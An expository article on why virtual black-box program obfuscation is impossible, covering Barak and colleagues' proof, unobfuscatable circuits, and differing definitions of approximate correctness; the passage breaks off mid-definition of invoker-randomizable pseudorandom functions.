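# The impossibility of approximate program obfuscation

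## Black-box obfuscation and three meanings of "approximately correct"

Program obfuscation means rewriting a computer program so that it still does the same job but its code no longer reveals how. An *obfuscator* is an algorithm that does this. Programmers have heuristic tools for obfuscation, but cryptographers want a guarantee. The most natural one is *virtual black-box* (VBB) security, which means that anything someone can efficiently work out from the obfuscated code, they could also have worked out by treating the program as a sealed box, choosing inputs and seeing only the outputs.

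A general-purpose obfuscator would be very useful. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of Alice, who has found a faster way to factor integers. She could sell Bob an obfuscated program that uses her method for some weaker task, such as breaking the RSA cryptosystem, without revealing the method to him. She could also publish an obfuscated copy of a secret-key encryption program, so that everyone could encrypt messages to her but only she could decrypt them. Diffie and Hellman suggested something similar in their original paper on public-key cryptography, before anyone had a concrete public-key system.

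Barak and colleagues proved in the same work, first published in 2001, that no obfuscator can achieve VBB security for every program. Their basic proof concerns obfuscators whose output computes exactly the same function as the original program. A possible way around it is to let the obfuscated program make occasional errors, so that it is only approximately correct. Whether this helps depends on what "approximately correct" means, and cryptographers have used the phrase in several senses that are easy to confuse.

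### Circuits, oracles and the definition

Barak and colleagues model a program as a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns n input bits into a string of output bits. A circuit C has a fixed input length and a fixed size, written |C|. Its gates can be described by a string of bits, so one program can take another program's circuit as input. The paper also covers Turing machines, which accept inputs of any length. An obfuscator for Turing machines would yield one for circuits, so a proof that rules out circuit obfuscators rules out both.

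*Oracle access* to a program means being able to submit inputs and receive the outputs without seeing the code. *Pseudorandom Functions*, a survey by Bogdanov and Rosen, opens with an example from Alan Turing. He had put a small program on a computer in Manchester that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another number within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict a new one. Someone with the code could predict any output at once, but testing every sixteen-figure number at two seconds each would take more than half a billion years.

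Barak and colleagues define a circuit obfuscator O as a randomised algorithm that satisfies three conditions:

- **Functionality.** Whatever circuit C goes in, the circuit O(C) that comes out gives the same answer as C on every input.
- **Polynomial slowdown.** Obfuscation may enlarge a circuit only polynomially: one fixed polynomial p satisfies |O(C)| ≤ p(|C|) for every C.
- **Virtual black-box property.** For every efficient algorithm A there are an efficient algorithm S and a negligible function α such that, for every circuit C,

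$$\left|\Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] - \Pr[S^{C}(1^{|C|}) = 1]\right| \le \alpha(|C|).$$

"Efficient" here means randomised and running in polynomial time, and a negligible function is one that eventually drops below 1/q for every polynomial q. The adversary A receives the obfuscated code and outputs a single bit. The *simulator* S receives only the size of C and oracle access to C (the superscript). If A outputs 1 on the obfuscated code with probability 0.8, then S must output 1 with probability very close to 0.8. S may depend on A, but the same S must work for every circuit. The definition requires only that S exists and doesn't include a method for constructing it from A.

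Without the size limit, the problem becomes trivial. An obfuscator could print the complete table of the circuit's inputs and outputs, which contains nothing beyond what oracle access provides. For 128-bit inputs, that table has 2<sup>128</sup> rows. Barak and colleagues note that it would count as a valid obfuscation if the size limit were removed and the simulator were allowed running time comparable to the table's size.

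A password checker illustrates the security condition. Let C output 1 on one secret 128-bit string a and 0 on everything else. If a is random, a simulator that makes a million queries will hit a with a probability of about 3 in 10<sup>33</sup>, so it can do essentially no better than guess whether the first bit of a is 1. Under VBB security, an adversary who has the obfuscated code can do essentially no better either. Cryptographers still use the condition in this form. *Quantum Cryptomania with Classical Communication without One-Way Functions* (2026), for example, contains a version for such one-point functions, with quantum algorithms as adversary and simulator. The impossibility concerns a single obfuscator for all programs. Several interesting families of programs do have VBB obfuscators under strong hardness assumptions, as Canetti, Kalai and Paneth (2015) point out in *On Obfuscation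 with Random Oracles*.

### Why the adversary outputs only one bit

The definition restricts the adversary to a yes-or-no answer, although a real attacker would want a whole key or the whole program. This is the weakest of four security conditions that Barak and colleagues consider. In the strongest, the adversary may output anything, and the simulator must produce an output that no efficient test can distinguish from the adversary's. In the second, the adversary succeeds if its output stands in some chosen relation to the original program, and the simulator must succeed about as often. In the third, the adversary tries to compute a function of the program, and in the weakest, that function has a one-bit value.

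The two most demanding versions fail because an adversary can simply output the code it received. That code agrees with the original program, and for many functions no simulator can produce such a program from queries alone. (Turing's challenge in effect relied on his function being one of these.) This does not make obfuscation hopeless, because the seller of a program is not harmed when a buyer has a working copy. An adversary limited to one bit of output cannot output the code.

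The one-bit condition is also the weakest of the four. An obfuscator that met any of the others would meet it too, so a proof that some programs violate even the one-bit condition rules out all four. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is too weak for most of the applications they have in mind. That would be a drawback for building an obfuscator, but it makes the impossibility result stronger, because the result also rules out any stronger, more useful guarantee.

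### The hardness assumptions

Nearly all results in this area assume that one-way functions or trapdoor permutations exist. Nobody has proved that either exists, though most cryptographers believe that both do.

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm can find any input that f maps to that value, except with negligible probability. Reyzin's *General One-Way and Trapdoor Functions* gives multiplication as a candidate. The function splits a string into two halves, reads each half as a number and outputs their product, so inverting it means finding two large factors. Reyzin calls the existence of one-way functions the minimal assumption for almost anything interesting in cryptography.

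A *pseudorandom function* has a secret key, and no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the function from a truly random one by querying it, even if the algorithm chooses each query based on earlier answers. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali introduced the idea in *How to Construct Random Functions*. As Bogdanov and Rosen recount, pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do, even though they seem to demand much more than one-wayness. They matter to obfuscation because the guarantee holds only for someone who lacks the key. Someone with only oracle access learns almost nothing about the function, but its ordinary code contains the key, which reveals everything.

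A *trapdoor permutation* is a one-to-one scrambling of a set that anyone can compute but only someone who holds an extra secret, the trapdoor, can efficiently undo. RSA is the standard example. Assuming that trapdoor permutations exist is stronger than assuming that one-way permutations exist. According to Barak (2005), *Lecture 13*, course notes on public-key cryptography, trapdoor permutations give public-key encryption, whereas one-way permutations, as far as anyone knows, do not. An impossibility result that rests on one-way functions alone is therefore more secure than one that needs trapdoor permutations, because it would still hold if someone found a fast algorithm for inverting RSA and all its relatives.

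### Errors on every input, rarely

An *approximate obfuscator* keeps polynomial slowdown and VBB security and loosens functionality. Barak and colleagues wanted to loosen it without losing the point of the exercise, which is that the obfuscated program can stand in for the original in any application. Their Definition 4.1 therefore puts the randomness in the obfuscator. Let D be the random circuit that comes out when one obfuscates a program for the function f. D is an *ε-approximate implementation* of f if, for every input x,

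$$\Pr_{D}[D(x) = f(x)] \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

The quantity ε is the *per-input error*. For any input fixed before the obfuscator runs, the resulting program is correct on it with probability at least 1 − ε. *On White-box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (2008) defines an obfuscator's correctness by the same condition with negligible ε, and also limits size and running time.

An obfuscator can have a small per-input error even if every program it outputs makes a mistake. Suppose an obfuscator for one-bit functions picks a random n-bit string r on each run and outputs a program that gives the wrong answer at r and the right answer everywhere else. Its per-input error is only 2<sup>−n</sup>, the chance that r equals a given input. *Quantum Cryptomania with Classical Communication without One-Way Functions* uses a stricter definition of correctness for its one-point functions, which takes each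 program's error on its worst input and then averages over programs. This obfuscator would fail to meet that definition, with an error of 1, because every program it outputs is wrong on some input.

A user could reduce per-input errors by taking a majority vote over several independent obfuscations of the same yes-or-no program. If the per-input error is 0.1, a vote over three obfuscations lowers it to at most 0.028. But the VBB condition guarantees security only when the adversary sees one obfuscated program, not three.

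### Errors on a small share of inputs

The other natural reading of "approximately correct" is that the program gets most inputs right. Canetti and colleagues define it for a family of functions F<sub>k</sub>, one for each key k. For every key of length n, an ε-approximate obfuscator in their sense satisfies

$$\Pr_{x}[O(k)(x) \ne F_k(x)] \le \varepsilon(n),$$

where x is a random element of the function's domain and the probability also runs over the coin tosses of the obfuscator. This is the *average error*. The formula looks almost the same as the one before it. The difference is that "for every x" has become "for a random x", and this lets the obfuscator concentrate its mistakes wherever it likes.

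Barak and colleagues use digital signatures to show how badly this can go. In a signature scheme, the owner of a secret signing key signs documents, and a verification program V outputs 1 on a document with a valid signature and 0 on anything else. Goldreich's *On the Use of Complexity in Cryptography* defines a scheme as secure if forging a signature is infeasible even for someone who can ask the owner to sign other documents of the forger's choice. V must therefore output 0 on almost all inputs, because if a noticeable share of random document-and-signature pairs passed the test, a forger could succeed by guessing.

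Suppose an obfuscator discards the verifier V and prints a program that always outputs 0. This program is tiny, leaks nothing about V, and has negligible average error on random inputs, so it satisfies the average-error definition very well. But it is useless, since it rejects genuine signatures as well as forgeries. Measuring per-input error reveals the problem, because the program is wrong in every run on any document the owner really signed, which makes its per-input error 1.

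Uniformly random inputs may be the wrong test for a verifier. Under a distribution that puts half its weight on properly signed documents, the always-reject program errs half the time. But someone would have to specify the relevant distribution for each program, and a general-purpose obfuscator isn't given that information. In other applications, only one particular distribution may matter, and Barak and colleagues accept that average error is enough for some of them.

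For yes-or-no functions, an impossibility result is also interesting only if it concerns errors below one half. An obfuscator can toss a coin and print either the program that always outputs 0 or the one that always outputs 1. The answer for each input is then correct with probability exactly one half, so the per-input error and the average error are both one half, and the output again contains no information about the original program.

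### How the two kinds of error compare

Small per-input error implies small average error. Suppose the chance of a mistake on each input is at most e, and choose any distribution on inputs before the obfuscator runs. Then the chance of a mistake on a random input is also at most e. This is a bound on average error as Canetti and colleagues define it, because their definition takes the probability over both the random input and the obfuscator's randomness.

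Often one wants a guarantee about the single program that the obfuscator outputs. Let W be the share of inputs, weighted by the distribution, on which that program is wrong. W varies from run to run, and its average over runs is at most e. If W exceeded √e in more than a fraction √e of the runs, those runs alone would push the average above √e × √e = e, which is impossible. So with probability at least 1 − √e, the program agrees with the original on at least a 1 − √e share of inputs. Barak and colleagues state the guarantee in this form.

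With e = 0.0001, the square root is 0.01, so at least 99% of the obfuscator's runs produce a program that is right on at least 99% of inputs. The square root gives the same percentage for runs and inputs, but the two can differ. The same e also implies that at least 90% of runs produce a program that is right on at least 99.9% of inputs, and that at least 99.9% of runs produce one that is right on at least 90%.

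The converse fails. The verifier is a counterexample, since its average error is close to 0 but its per-input error is 1. The failure is not specific to signatures. A program that is always wrong on the all-zeros string and right elsewhere has average error 2<sup>−n</sup> on uniform inputs, but its per-input error is also 1.

For impossibility results, the order is reversed, and ruling out small average error is the stronger and harder result, because every obfuscator with small per-input error also has small average error. The proof needs functions for which every program that is correct on enough random inputs reveals the secret. Not every function that is hard to learn from queries has this property. Signature verifiers, for example, are hard to learn exactly, but a program that always rejects approximately obfuscates them because it is correct on almost all random inputs. Barak and colleagues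 proved impossibility for per-input error and left average error as an open problem.

### Programs that may decline to answer

*On the impossibility of approximate obfuscation and applications to resettable cryptography* (Bitansky and Paneth, 2013) took up that problem and also considered a different kind of imperfection, in which the obfuscated program may output a special symbol ⊥, meaning "no answer", with probability close to 1. Any answer it does give must be correct.

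This is more lenient than average error because the program may leave most inputs unanswered, but much stricter because it may not answer any of them wrongly. A program that gives no answer on 98% of inputs would be worthless for most purposes, but its user can always tell which answers are missing, whereas the user of a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs can't tell which answers are wrong. The always-reject verifier does not qualify, because a 0 on a valid signature is a wrong answer, not a missing one.

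For yes-or-no functions, replacing each ⊥ with a coin toss turns a program that sometimes outputs ⊥ into one that sometimes answers wrongly. The program that output ⊥ on 98% of inputs then answers correctly on the other 2% and on about half of the 98%, or about 51% in total. An impossibility proof that covered every average error below one half would therefore also cover programs that output ⊥, at least for functions with one-bit outputs. The reverse conversion is not as simple, because nothing marks which of an ordinary approximate program's answers are wrong. A separate treatment of ⊥ is still worthwhile because it needs a weaker assumption. Bitansky and Paneth rule out obfuscators whose programs may output ⊥ using only one-way functions, while their result for average error uses trapdoor permutations.

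## 2001: the proof that exact obfuscation is impossible

The proof by Barak and colleagues starts from the difference between having a program's code and being able to query it. Code, even when scrambled, is a short description of the whole function, and anyone who has it can give it to another program as input. Someone with oracle access has only the answers received so far. This difference disappears if a few queries are enough to learn the function completely, because anyone can then write an equivalent program. The proof therefore uses a function that nobody can learn from queries, together with a second program that can recognise code that computes it.

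### Two programs that no obfuscator can hide together

Choose two random k-bit secrets, a and b. The first program, C, returns b on input a and a string of k zeros on every other input. The second program, D, takes a program P as its input, runs P on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b:

$$C(x)=\begin{cases} b & \text{if } x=a\\ 0^k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad D(P)=\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(a)=b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

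Suppose an adversary receives obfuscated versions of C and D. It can run the obfuscated D on the obfuscated C and output the result without understanding either program. The result is always 1, because the obfuscated C still maps a to b and the obfuscated D still tests whether its input program does that.

Now replace C with Z, a program that outputs k zeros on every input. The same adversary outputs 1 only if b is all zeros, which has probability 2<sup>−k</sup>. So it can tell C from Z almost perfectly.

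A simulator with oracle access can't tell C from Z. They differ only at a, so the simulator has to query that exact string to detect a difference. As with the password checker, a million guesses at a 128-bit secret succeed with a probability of only about 2<sup>−108</sup>. Queries to D don't help either. D outputs 1 only if it is given a program that maps a to b, and since b is random, any program the simulator submits does this with probability 2<sup>−128</sup>.

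The simulator therefore outputs 1 about equally often whether it is querying C or Z. The adversary outputs 1 with probability 1 for C and 2<sup>−128</sup> for Z, so the simulator cannot match it in both cases, as VBB security requires.

This argument has a small gap when the programs are Turing machines. The program that D receives might run forever, so D has to stop it after some fixed polynomial number of steps and output 0. The attack would fail if the obfuscated C could not finish within that limit. But an obfuscator is allowed to slow programs down only polynomially, so the designer of D can set a long enough limit.

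### Joining the two into one program

The VBB definition covers an adversary who sees one obfuscated program, so Barak and colleagues combine C and D into a single program, F. F takes an extra input bit, called a selector bit, and behaves like C if the bit is 0 and like D if it is 1. Querying F gives the same information as querying C and D separately.

An adversary with an obfuscated F can fix the selector bit at 0 to get a program for C, and at 1 to get a program for D. The adversary then runs the program for D on the program for C, as before. Comparing F with a program that joins Z and D gives the same contradiction, so no obfuscator works for all Turing machines. This part of the proof needs no unproven assumption.

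*Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Block, 2026), a set of slides for a graduate course, presents a more compact version with three secrets, a, b and c, and one program. On input a, the program returns b. On any input that describes a program mapping a to b, it returns c. On any other input, it gives no answer. The program itself maps a to b, so running an obfuscated copy on its own code produces c. With each query, someone who can only query the program can succeed by guessing a or by submitting a program that happens to map a to b. If the secrets are k bits long, the chance of success after q queries is at most 2q/2<sup>k</sup>, or about 2<sup>−107</sup> for a million queries and 128-bit secrets.

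### Why the argument fails for circuits

A Turing machine can take its own code as input. A circuit can't, because its description is longer than the fixed-length input it accepts.

This is easy to handle as long as C and D are separate circuits. The obfuscated C has at most p(|C|) bits for some fixed polynomial p, so the designer can give D at least that many input wires. Obfuscating D may add gates but doesn't change the number of input wires.

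This no longer works once C and D form one circuit. The obfuscator outputs one circuit for F, and fixing the selector bit gives one circuit for C and one for D, each about as large as the whole. Suppose D has 10,000 input wires. The joined circuit has at least as many, so its description is longer than 10,000 bits. The description of the circuit for C is also longer than 10,000 bits, which is too long to be an input to D. Giving D a million input wires doesn't help, because the joined circuit's description then exceeds a million bits.

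### Running a circuit on encrypted bits

Barak and colleagues call their solution to this problem the technical core of their main results. They redesign D so that it never has to take in a whole circuit. The new D lets someone who has a circuit run it on the secret input a, one gate at a time, while every bit in the computation stays encrypted. D contains the key K of a scheme that encrypts single bits, and it has three parts:

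- Given a number i, D outputs an encryption of the i-th bit of a.
- Given two encrypted bits and the truth table of a gate, D decrypts the bits, applies the gate and outputs an encryption of the result.
- Given k encrypted bits, D decrypts them and outputs a if they spell out b. Otherwise it outputs zeros.

Every query to D is short, no matter how large the circuit is. With 128-bit secrets and an obfuscated C of a million gates, the computation takes 128 queries for the bits of a, a million for the gates and one at the end. No query contains more than 128 encrypted bits.

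A toy example with two-bit secrets shows the procedure. Let a be 10 and b be 11, so C returns 11 on input 10 and 00 on the other three inputs. Two gates can compute this. The first negates the second input bit, and the second takes the AND of that result and the first input bit. Both output wires carry the second gate's value. In the table, u<sub>1</sub> to u<sub>4</sub> are encrypted bits.

| Step | Query to D | Answer | Bit inside |
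|---|---|---|---|
| First bit of a | the number 1 | u<sub>1</sub> | 1 |
| Second bit of a | the number 2 | u<sub>2</sub> | 0 |
| First gate | u<sub>2</sub>, u<sub>2</sub> and the truth table for "negate the first bit" | u<sub>3</sub> | 1 |
| Second gate | u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>3</sub> and the truth table for AND | u<sub>4</sub> | 1 |
| Test | u<sub>4</sub>, u<sub>4</sub> | 10, which is a | |

The adversary never sees the last column. It passes encrypted bits back and forth without knowing their values, and receives *a* unencrypted in the final answer. It can then run *C* on *a* to obtain *b*.

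If the circuit had been Z, the final query would have contained two encryptions of 0, and D would have returned zeros. The adversary runs the first half of the program on the string D returned and outputs 1 if the result is not all zeros. It outputs 1 with probability 1 − 2<sup>−k</sup> for C (the exception is when b is all zeros) and never for Z.

An obfuscator might turn the two gates into a large, complicated network. This doesn't protect the secret, because the adversary can process any network of gates in the same way, and the final test depends only on the network's output on input a.

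### Why queries to the new D reveal nothing

A simulator that can only query C has no gates to process. It can still query D and evaluate any circuit of its own on the encrypted bits of a. But to make D output a, it has to submit encryptions of the bits of b. Since b is random and independent of a and K, the simulator can only guess b.

The encryption also has to hide a. To encrypt a bit, the scheme picks a random string r and outputs r together with the XOR of the bit and f<sub>K</sub>(r), where f<sub>K</sub> is a pseudorandom function with one-bit outputs. Such functions can be built from any one-way function. Anyone who has K can recompute f<sub>K</sub>(r) and remove it, but without K, an encryption of 0 looks the same as an encryption of 1. An ordinary circuit is deterministic, so D generates its random strings by applying a second pseudorandom function to its own input.

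Barak and colleagues show that the encryption remains secure even though D processes gates for an attacker, who can submit any ciphertexts, including made-up ones, and receive new ciphertexts that depend on their contents. The proof replaces D's answers to gate queries with encryptions of 0, one at a time, starting with the last.

If one of these replacements noticeably changed the attacker's behaviour, someone could use the attacker to break the encryption scheme. They would answer the earlier gate queries honestly by requesting decryptions, insert an unknown ciphertext as the answer in question, and answer all later queries with encryptions of 0, which require no decryption. The attacker's behaviour would then reveal whether the unknown ciphertext contained a 0 or a 1. The scheme based on pseudorandom functions is secure against anyone who can request decryptions only before seeing the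 ciphertext they want to break, so no such attacker exists. After all the replacements, the answers to gate queries carry no information. By the same kind of argument, we can then replace the encrypted bits of a with encryptions of zeros, which leaves the attacker with no information about a.

Computing on encrypted bits usually requires *fully homomorphic encryption*, a much more powerful tool that lets anyone do it without the key. Cryptographers had wanted such a scheme since 1978, but Craig Gentry found the first plausible one only in 2009 (Barak 2016, *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*). The 2001 proof did not need one because D contains the key, so it can simply decrypt the bits, compute the result and encrypt it again.

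Block assumes a fully homomorphic encryption scheme and gets a shorter proof for circuits. The circuit outputs b on input a, c on any encryption of b, and an encryption of a on input 0. It doesn't need to help evaluate gates, because anyone can homomorphically evaluate the obfuscated circuit on the encryption of a. This produces an encryption of b, which the adversary feeds back into the circuit to obtain c. The proof requires a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

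### What the proof assumes

If one-way functions exist, no obfuscator, even one with unlimited running time, can achieve VBB security for every circuit. For efficient obfuscators, which run in polynomial time, Barak and colleagues do not need this assumption, because an efficient obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function.

To see why, take circuits that output a secret bit t on a secret k-bit input a and output 0 everywhere else. Let g be the function that takes a, t and the obfuscator's coin tosses and outputs the obfuscated circuit. It has the two properties of a one-way function:

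- **Easy to compute.** Evaluating g just means running the obfuscator, which is efficient.
- **Hard to invert.** The obfuscated circuit determines t, because it outputs 1 somewhere if t is 1 and nowhere if t is 0. Anyone who could invert g would therefore learn t. But, as with the password checker, VBB security means that no efficient algorithm can guess t from the obfuscated code with a probability noticeably above one half.

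If an efficient circuit obfuscator existed, one-way functions would exist too, and the main theorem would then rule out the obfuscator. Efficient circuit obfuscators therefore don't exist, whether or not one-way functions do. The proof for obfuscators with unlimited running time still needs the assumption that one-way functions exist.

The circuit proof also relies on the adversary being able to see every gate. Barak and colleagues show this by imagining a world in which all programs can call a shared oracle. The oracle can turn a circuit and some coin tosses into a random-looking label, or take a label and an input and return the output of the corresponding circuit. Efficient VBB obfuscators exist in this world, because publishing a circuit's label obfuscates it. The attack fails because the obfuscated program is essentially one giant gate, a call to the oracle. D would have to process that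 gate on encrypted bits, but D is part of the circuit behind the label, and in this world a circuit can't make oracle calls longer than its own description. If the oracle's input length is fixed and circuits may be larger than that, D can include a part that handles oracle calls, and obfuscation is again impossible.

### From one bit to the whole source code

The proof so far shows that obfuscated code reveals one bit of information, whether the program contains C or Z. Barak and colleagues proved only this in the 2001 conference version. Their family of programs joined D with either C or Z, depending on a coin toss, and the secret was the outcome.

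The full version gives away much more. In it, Barak and colleagues define an *unobfuscatable circuit ensemble*, which is a probability distribution over circuits for each security parameter k, with three properties:

- **Efficiency.** The circuits have polynomial size, and one can sample them in polynomial time.
- **Unlearnability.** Each circuit H has an associated string π(H) that looks random to anyone with oracle access. An efficient algorithm that can query H and receives either π(H) or a random string of the same length can't tell which one it has.
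- **Reverse-engineerability.** There is one efficient algorithm that takes any circuit computing the same function as H and outputs H itself.

The last property is surprisingly strong, because many different circuits compute the same function and the algorithm has to recover the one that the obfuscator started from.

By Theorem 3.11, such an ensemble exists if one-way functions do. The sampling algorithm chooses random k-bit secrets a, b and c, and a random D for a and b. It then builds the circuit H by joining C, D and a new component with a selector. The new component outputs the complete code of D along with c on input a, and zeros on every other input. The string π(H) is c.

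Given any equivalent circuit, an attacker can reconstruct H in four steps:

1. Split the circuit into its three components by fixing the selector.
2. Run the first component through the second, gate by gate, to obtain a.
3. Run the first component on a to obtain b.
4. Run the third component on a to obtain c and the original code of D.

The attacker now has everything that went into H and can assemble it as its designer did. The third component is essential because D also contains cryptographic keys. The gate-by-gate procedure only queries D, so it yields the value a but not the keys, and the attacker can't rely on reading the keys from its own copy of D because that copy may be scrambled.

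Oracle access, however, reveals nothing about c. The first and third components output only zeros unless queried at a, and the encryption hides a. If c were replaced with an unrelated random string, an efficient algorithm limited to queries would detect the change with only negligible probability.

Functions with these properties are called *unobfuscatable functions*. Their existence rules out both a general-purpose obfuscator and one built just for this family. This holds even if the obfuscator can run for any length of time, has to work on only a small but non-negligible fraction of the family, and has to hide only the first bit of c from the one attack described above.

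### Whether the counterexample is too artificial

Barak and colleagues call H a "somewhat contrived counterexample", and nobody would write a program like it except to prove a theorem about obfuscation. An obfuscator that fails on such programs could conceivably still work on all the programs people care about. Barak and colleagues agree that some restricted class of useful programs might be obfuscatable and consider it an interesting question, but they give reasons to think that avoiding the counterexample is harder than it looks.

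The counterexample isn't especially complicated. Computing it takes about as much computation as a pseudorandom function. If factoring is hard, a version of it even fits into constant-depth threshold circuits, a very restricted kind of circuit. A class of programs too simple to include the counterexample would therefore exclude much of cryptography.

A stronger reply is that one can build the counterexample into programs that people do care about. Take any secure signature scheme with signing key SK and signing algorithm S that uses no randomness. Sample an unobfuscatable circuit H whose secret string π(H) is as long as SK, and define a new signing algorithm by

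$$S'(m) = \big(S_{SK}(m),\; H(m),\; SK \oplus \pi(H)\big),$$

where ⊕ is bitwise XOR. The new signing key consists of SK and H. The verification key stays the same, and the verifier checks only the first part of the signature and ignores the rest.

The new scheme is as secure as the old one against a forger who can only ask for signatures. The forger sees ordinary signatures, some outputs of H, and the signing key masked by π(H). Since π(H) looks random to anyone who can only query H, the masked key looks random too. For instance, if SK is 1011 and π(H) is 0110, every signature ends in 1101, which is useless without the mask.

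But someone who has a program that computes S′, even a thoroughly obfuscated one, can recover the signing key. The middle part of the program's output gives them a program that computes the same function as H. They can use this second program to recover H itself and then compute π(H), which is 0110. XORing 0110 with 1101 gives the key, 1011. The full version needs a long secret string because a single hidden bit could not mask a whole key.

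Barak and colleagues use the same idea to build a private-key encryption scheme that is secure in normal use but whose key anyone can extract from any program that encrypts with it. If Alice published an obfuscated encryption program for this scheme, she would reveal her key. So no general method can turn every secure private-key scheme into a public-key scheme by obfuscating the encryption program. Cryptographers can still construct public-key encryption in other ways.

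Secure encryption is randomised, which complicates the encryption result. In 2001, Barak and colleagues avoided the issue by considering deterministic encryption with a weaker notion of security. The full version of their paper covers randomised schemes and requires only that the obfuscated program produce ciphertexts with the right distribution. Requiring the same ciphertext for the same coin tosses would have made the result trivial, because one could take any secure scheme and attach to each ciphertext the key XORed with some extra coin tosses. Anyone allowed to choose those coin tosses could then read off the key without any obfuscated code.

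Barak and colleagues also construct unobfuscatable pseudorandom functions by replacing the zeros in H's output with the values of another pseudorandom function. These functions matter because cryptographers often prove a protocol secure assuming that everyone shares a random function, then substitute a concrete function in practice. Not every obfuscated pseudorandom function is a safe substitute, although one would seem ideal. For many natural protocols, including the Fiat–Shamir signature scheme, there is a pseudorandom function that makes the protocol insecure as soon as anyone publishes a program for it, obfuscated or not.

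These schemes are also contrived, since no sensible designer would attach a masked copy of the signing key to every signature. But they show that the problem is not confined to the VBB definition. Any definition that guaranteed protection for the signing program of every secure signature scheme would have to cover these schemes too, and no obfuscator can protect them. An obfuscator might still protect the signing program of a particular scheme, but its designers would have to prove this using properties of that scheme beyond its security.

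## 2001 to 2012: obfuscators that err rarely on every input

The proofs so far concern programs that compute exactly the right function. In 2001, Barak and colleagues announced that their result also covers approximate obfuscators with a small error rate on each input, but they left the proof to the full version, which the *Journal of the ACM* published in 2012. The exact proof does not carry over directly, because an obfuscated program can have an error rate close to zero on every input and still defeat that proof's attack every time.

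### How one planted error stops the attack

Besides C and D, the unobfuscatable circuit H has a third component, which we call T. When given the secret input a, T returns c and the code of D. Fixing the selector in an obfuscated copy of H gives three programs, C′, D′ and T′, that are supposed to compute the same functions as C, D and T.

Rare errors would hardly matter if the attacker chose every query before the obfuscator ran. For example, if the attack sent 1,000 queries to D′ and the chance of error on each input were one in a million, the probability of at least one wrong answer would be at most 0.1%.

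The attacker can't write down its queries to D′ in advance, because it runs C′ gate by gate on encrypted bits and the queries depend on the gates in C′. The obfuscator produces C′ and D′ together, so its designer can make D′ err on inputs that depend on C′. A per-input error bound limits mistakes only on inputs fixed before the obfuscator runs, so it doesn't cover these queries.

Barak and colleagues describe an obfuscator that exploits this:

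1. It picks C′ at random from an enormous set of circuits that all compute C.
2. It runs the attack on C′, using correct programs for D and T, and records the queries.
3. It finds a query that no other circuit in the set would lead to, and changes the answer that D′ gives to it.

The attack now receives a wrong answer every time. But the error on each input is tiny, because each query gets a wrong answer for at most one circuit in the set. If the set contains 2<sup>100</sup> circuits, that error is at most 2<sup>−100</sup>.

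Such a set is easy to construct. Take a circuit for C and choose 100 wires on the path to one of its output bits. On each wire, either insert two NOT gates in a row or leave it alone. All 2<sup>100</sup> resulting circuits compute the same function, since two NOT gates cancel out. But they lead to different queries, because D derives the randomness for each encryption from the query it has just received. Adding two NOT gates to a wire replaces the ciphertext of its bit, which alters the next query, which alters the next ciphertext, and so on down the path. By the last gate, the query is effectively unique to that combination of 100 choices. If D′ encrypts the wrong bit there, the final test doesn't find b and returns zeros instead of a.

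None of this makes the obfuscated program secure, because the designer has tailored the error to one known attack. An attacker who first added a few NOT gates of their own would send different queries and avoid the error. The designer could try to anticipate that too, so a proof of impossibility needs an attack that works wherever the errors are.

### Re-encrypting the bits before each query

The simplest solution would be an attack whose queries do not depend on the gates in C′. Some queries already meet this condition, since the attack always requests the encrypted bits of a with the numbers 1 to k and runs T′ only on a. The gate queries do depend on C′. Barak and colleagues do not make them completely independent of it, but they show that a slightly weaker property is enough.

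A gate query consists of two encrypted bits and a truth table. Suppose the attacker could replace each ciphertext with a fresh random encryption of the same bit before sending the query. The new ciphertexts would not depend on the earlier computation, apart from the bits they encrypt, so the gates in C′ could influence the query only through the two bits and the truth table. A truth table for two input bits has four entries, so there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible tables and 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 possible cases.

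This limits what a designer can achieve by planting errors. Imagine drawing 64 random queries before the obfuscator runs, one for each case. D′ answers each of them wrongly with probability at most ε, so the probability that it answers any of the 64 wrongly is at most 64ε. The gates in C′ then determine which of the 64 the attack uses. Whatever the choice, the attack gets a wrong answer only if one of the 64 answers was wrong, so each gate query fails with probability at most 64ε. (The attacker can't actually draw these queries in advance, because encrypting bits requires the key K. The calculation needs only that a re-encrypted query has the same distribution as one of the imagined ones.)

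Re-encryption makes the planted error from the earlier example harmless. The altered query contains two particular ciphertexts, each with its own random string. If these strings are 128 bits long, a freshly encrypted pair of bits matches both with probability at most 2<sup>−256</sup>.

### Why the caller must not choose the encryption's randomness

The encryption scheme from the exact proof encrypts a bit as a random string s together with the XOR of the bit and f<sub>K</sub>(s). An attacker can't re-encrypt bits without help, because changing s requires computing f<sub>K</sub> on a new string, which takes the key.

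D has the key, however, and it already produces a new encryption whenever it answers a gate query. If each answer were a fresh random encryption, the attacker's later queries would automatically contain fresh random encryptions. But D is an ordinary circuit and can't generate randomness, so the caller has to supply it as an extra input r.

Using r directly as the random string in D's answer would help an attacker who has the obfuscated code, but it would also let someone with only oracle access read the secret a.

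For example, the caller can ask for a<sub>1</sub>, the first bit of a, and receive the ciphertext (s, f<sub>K</sub>(s) ⊕ a<sub>1</sub>). The caller then sends a gate query with r = s and a truth table that always outputs 0. D has to encrypt a 0 using s, so it returns (s, f<sub>K</sub>(s)). XORing the second halves of the two ciphertexts gives a<sub>1</sub>.

Two queries per bit are enough, so 256 queries reveal a 128-bit secret. The caller can then query C and T on a to obtain b, c and the code of D, and so learn all of H. That would break the impossibility proof, which needs a function that nobody can learn from queries.

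D therefore needs a source of randomness that the caller can make random but can't control.

### Invoker-randomizable pseudorandom functions

Barak and colleagues meet this need with what they call an *invoker-randomizable pseudorandom function*, the invoker being whoever calls it. D contains a second secret key, L. When it receives two ciphertexts and a truth table, which together form a string x, along with the caller's n-bit string r, it encrypts its answer using the random string φ<sub>L</sub>(x, r). The function φ has n-bit outputs and satisfies two conditions:

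- **Pseudorandomness.** No efficient algorithm without L can distinguish φ<sub>L</sub> from a truly random function by querying it.
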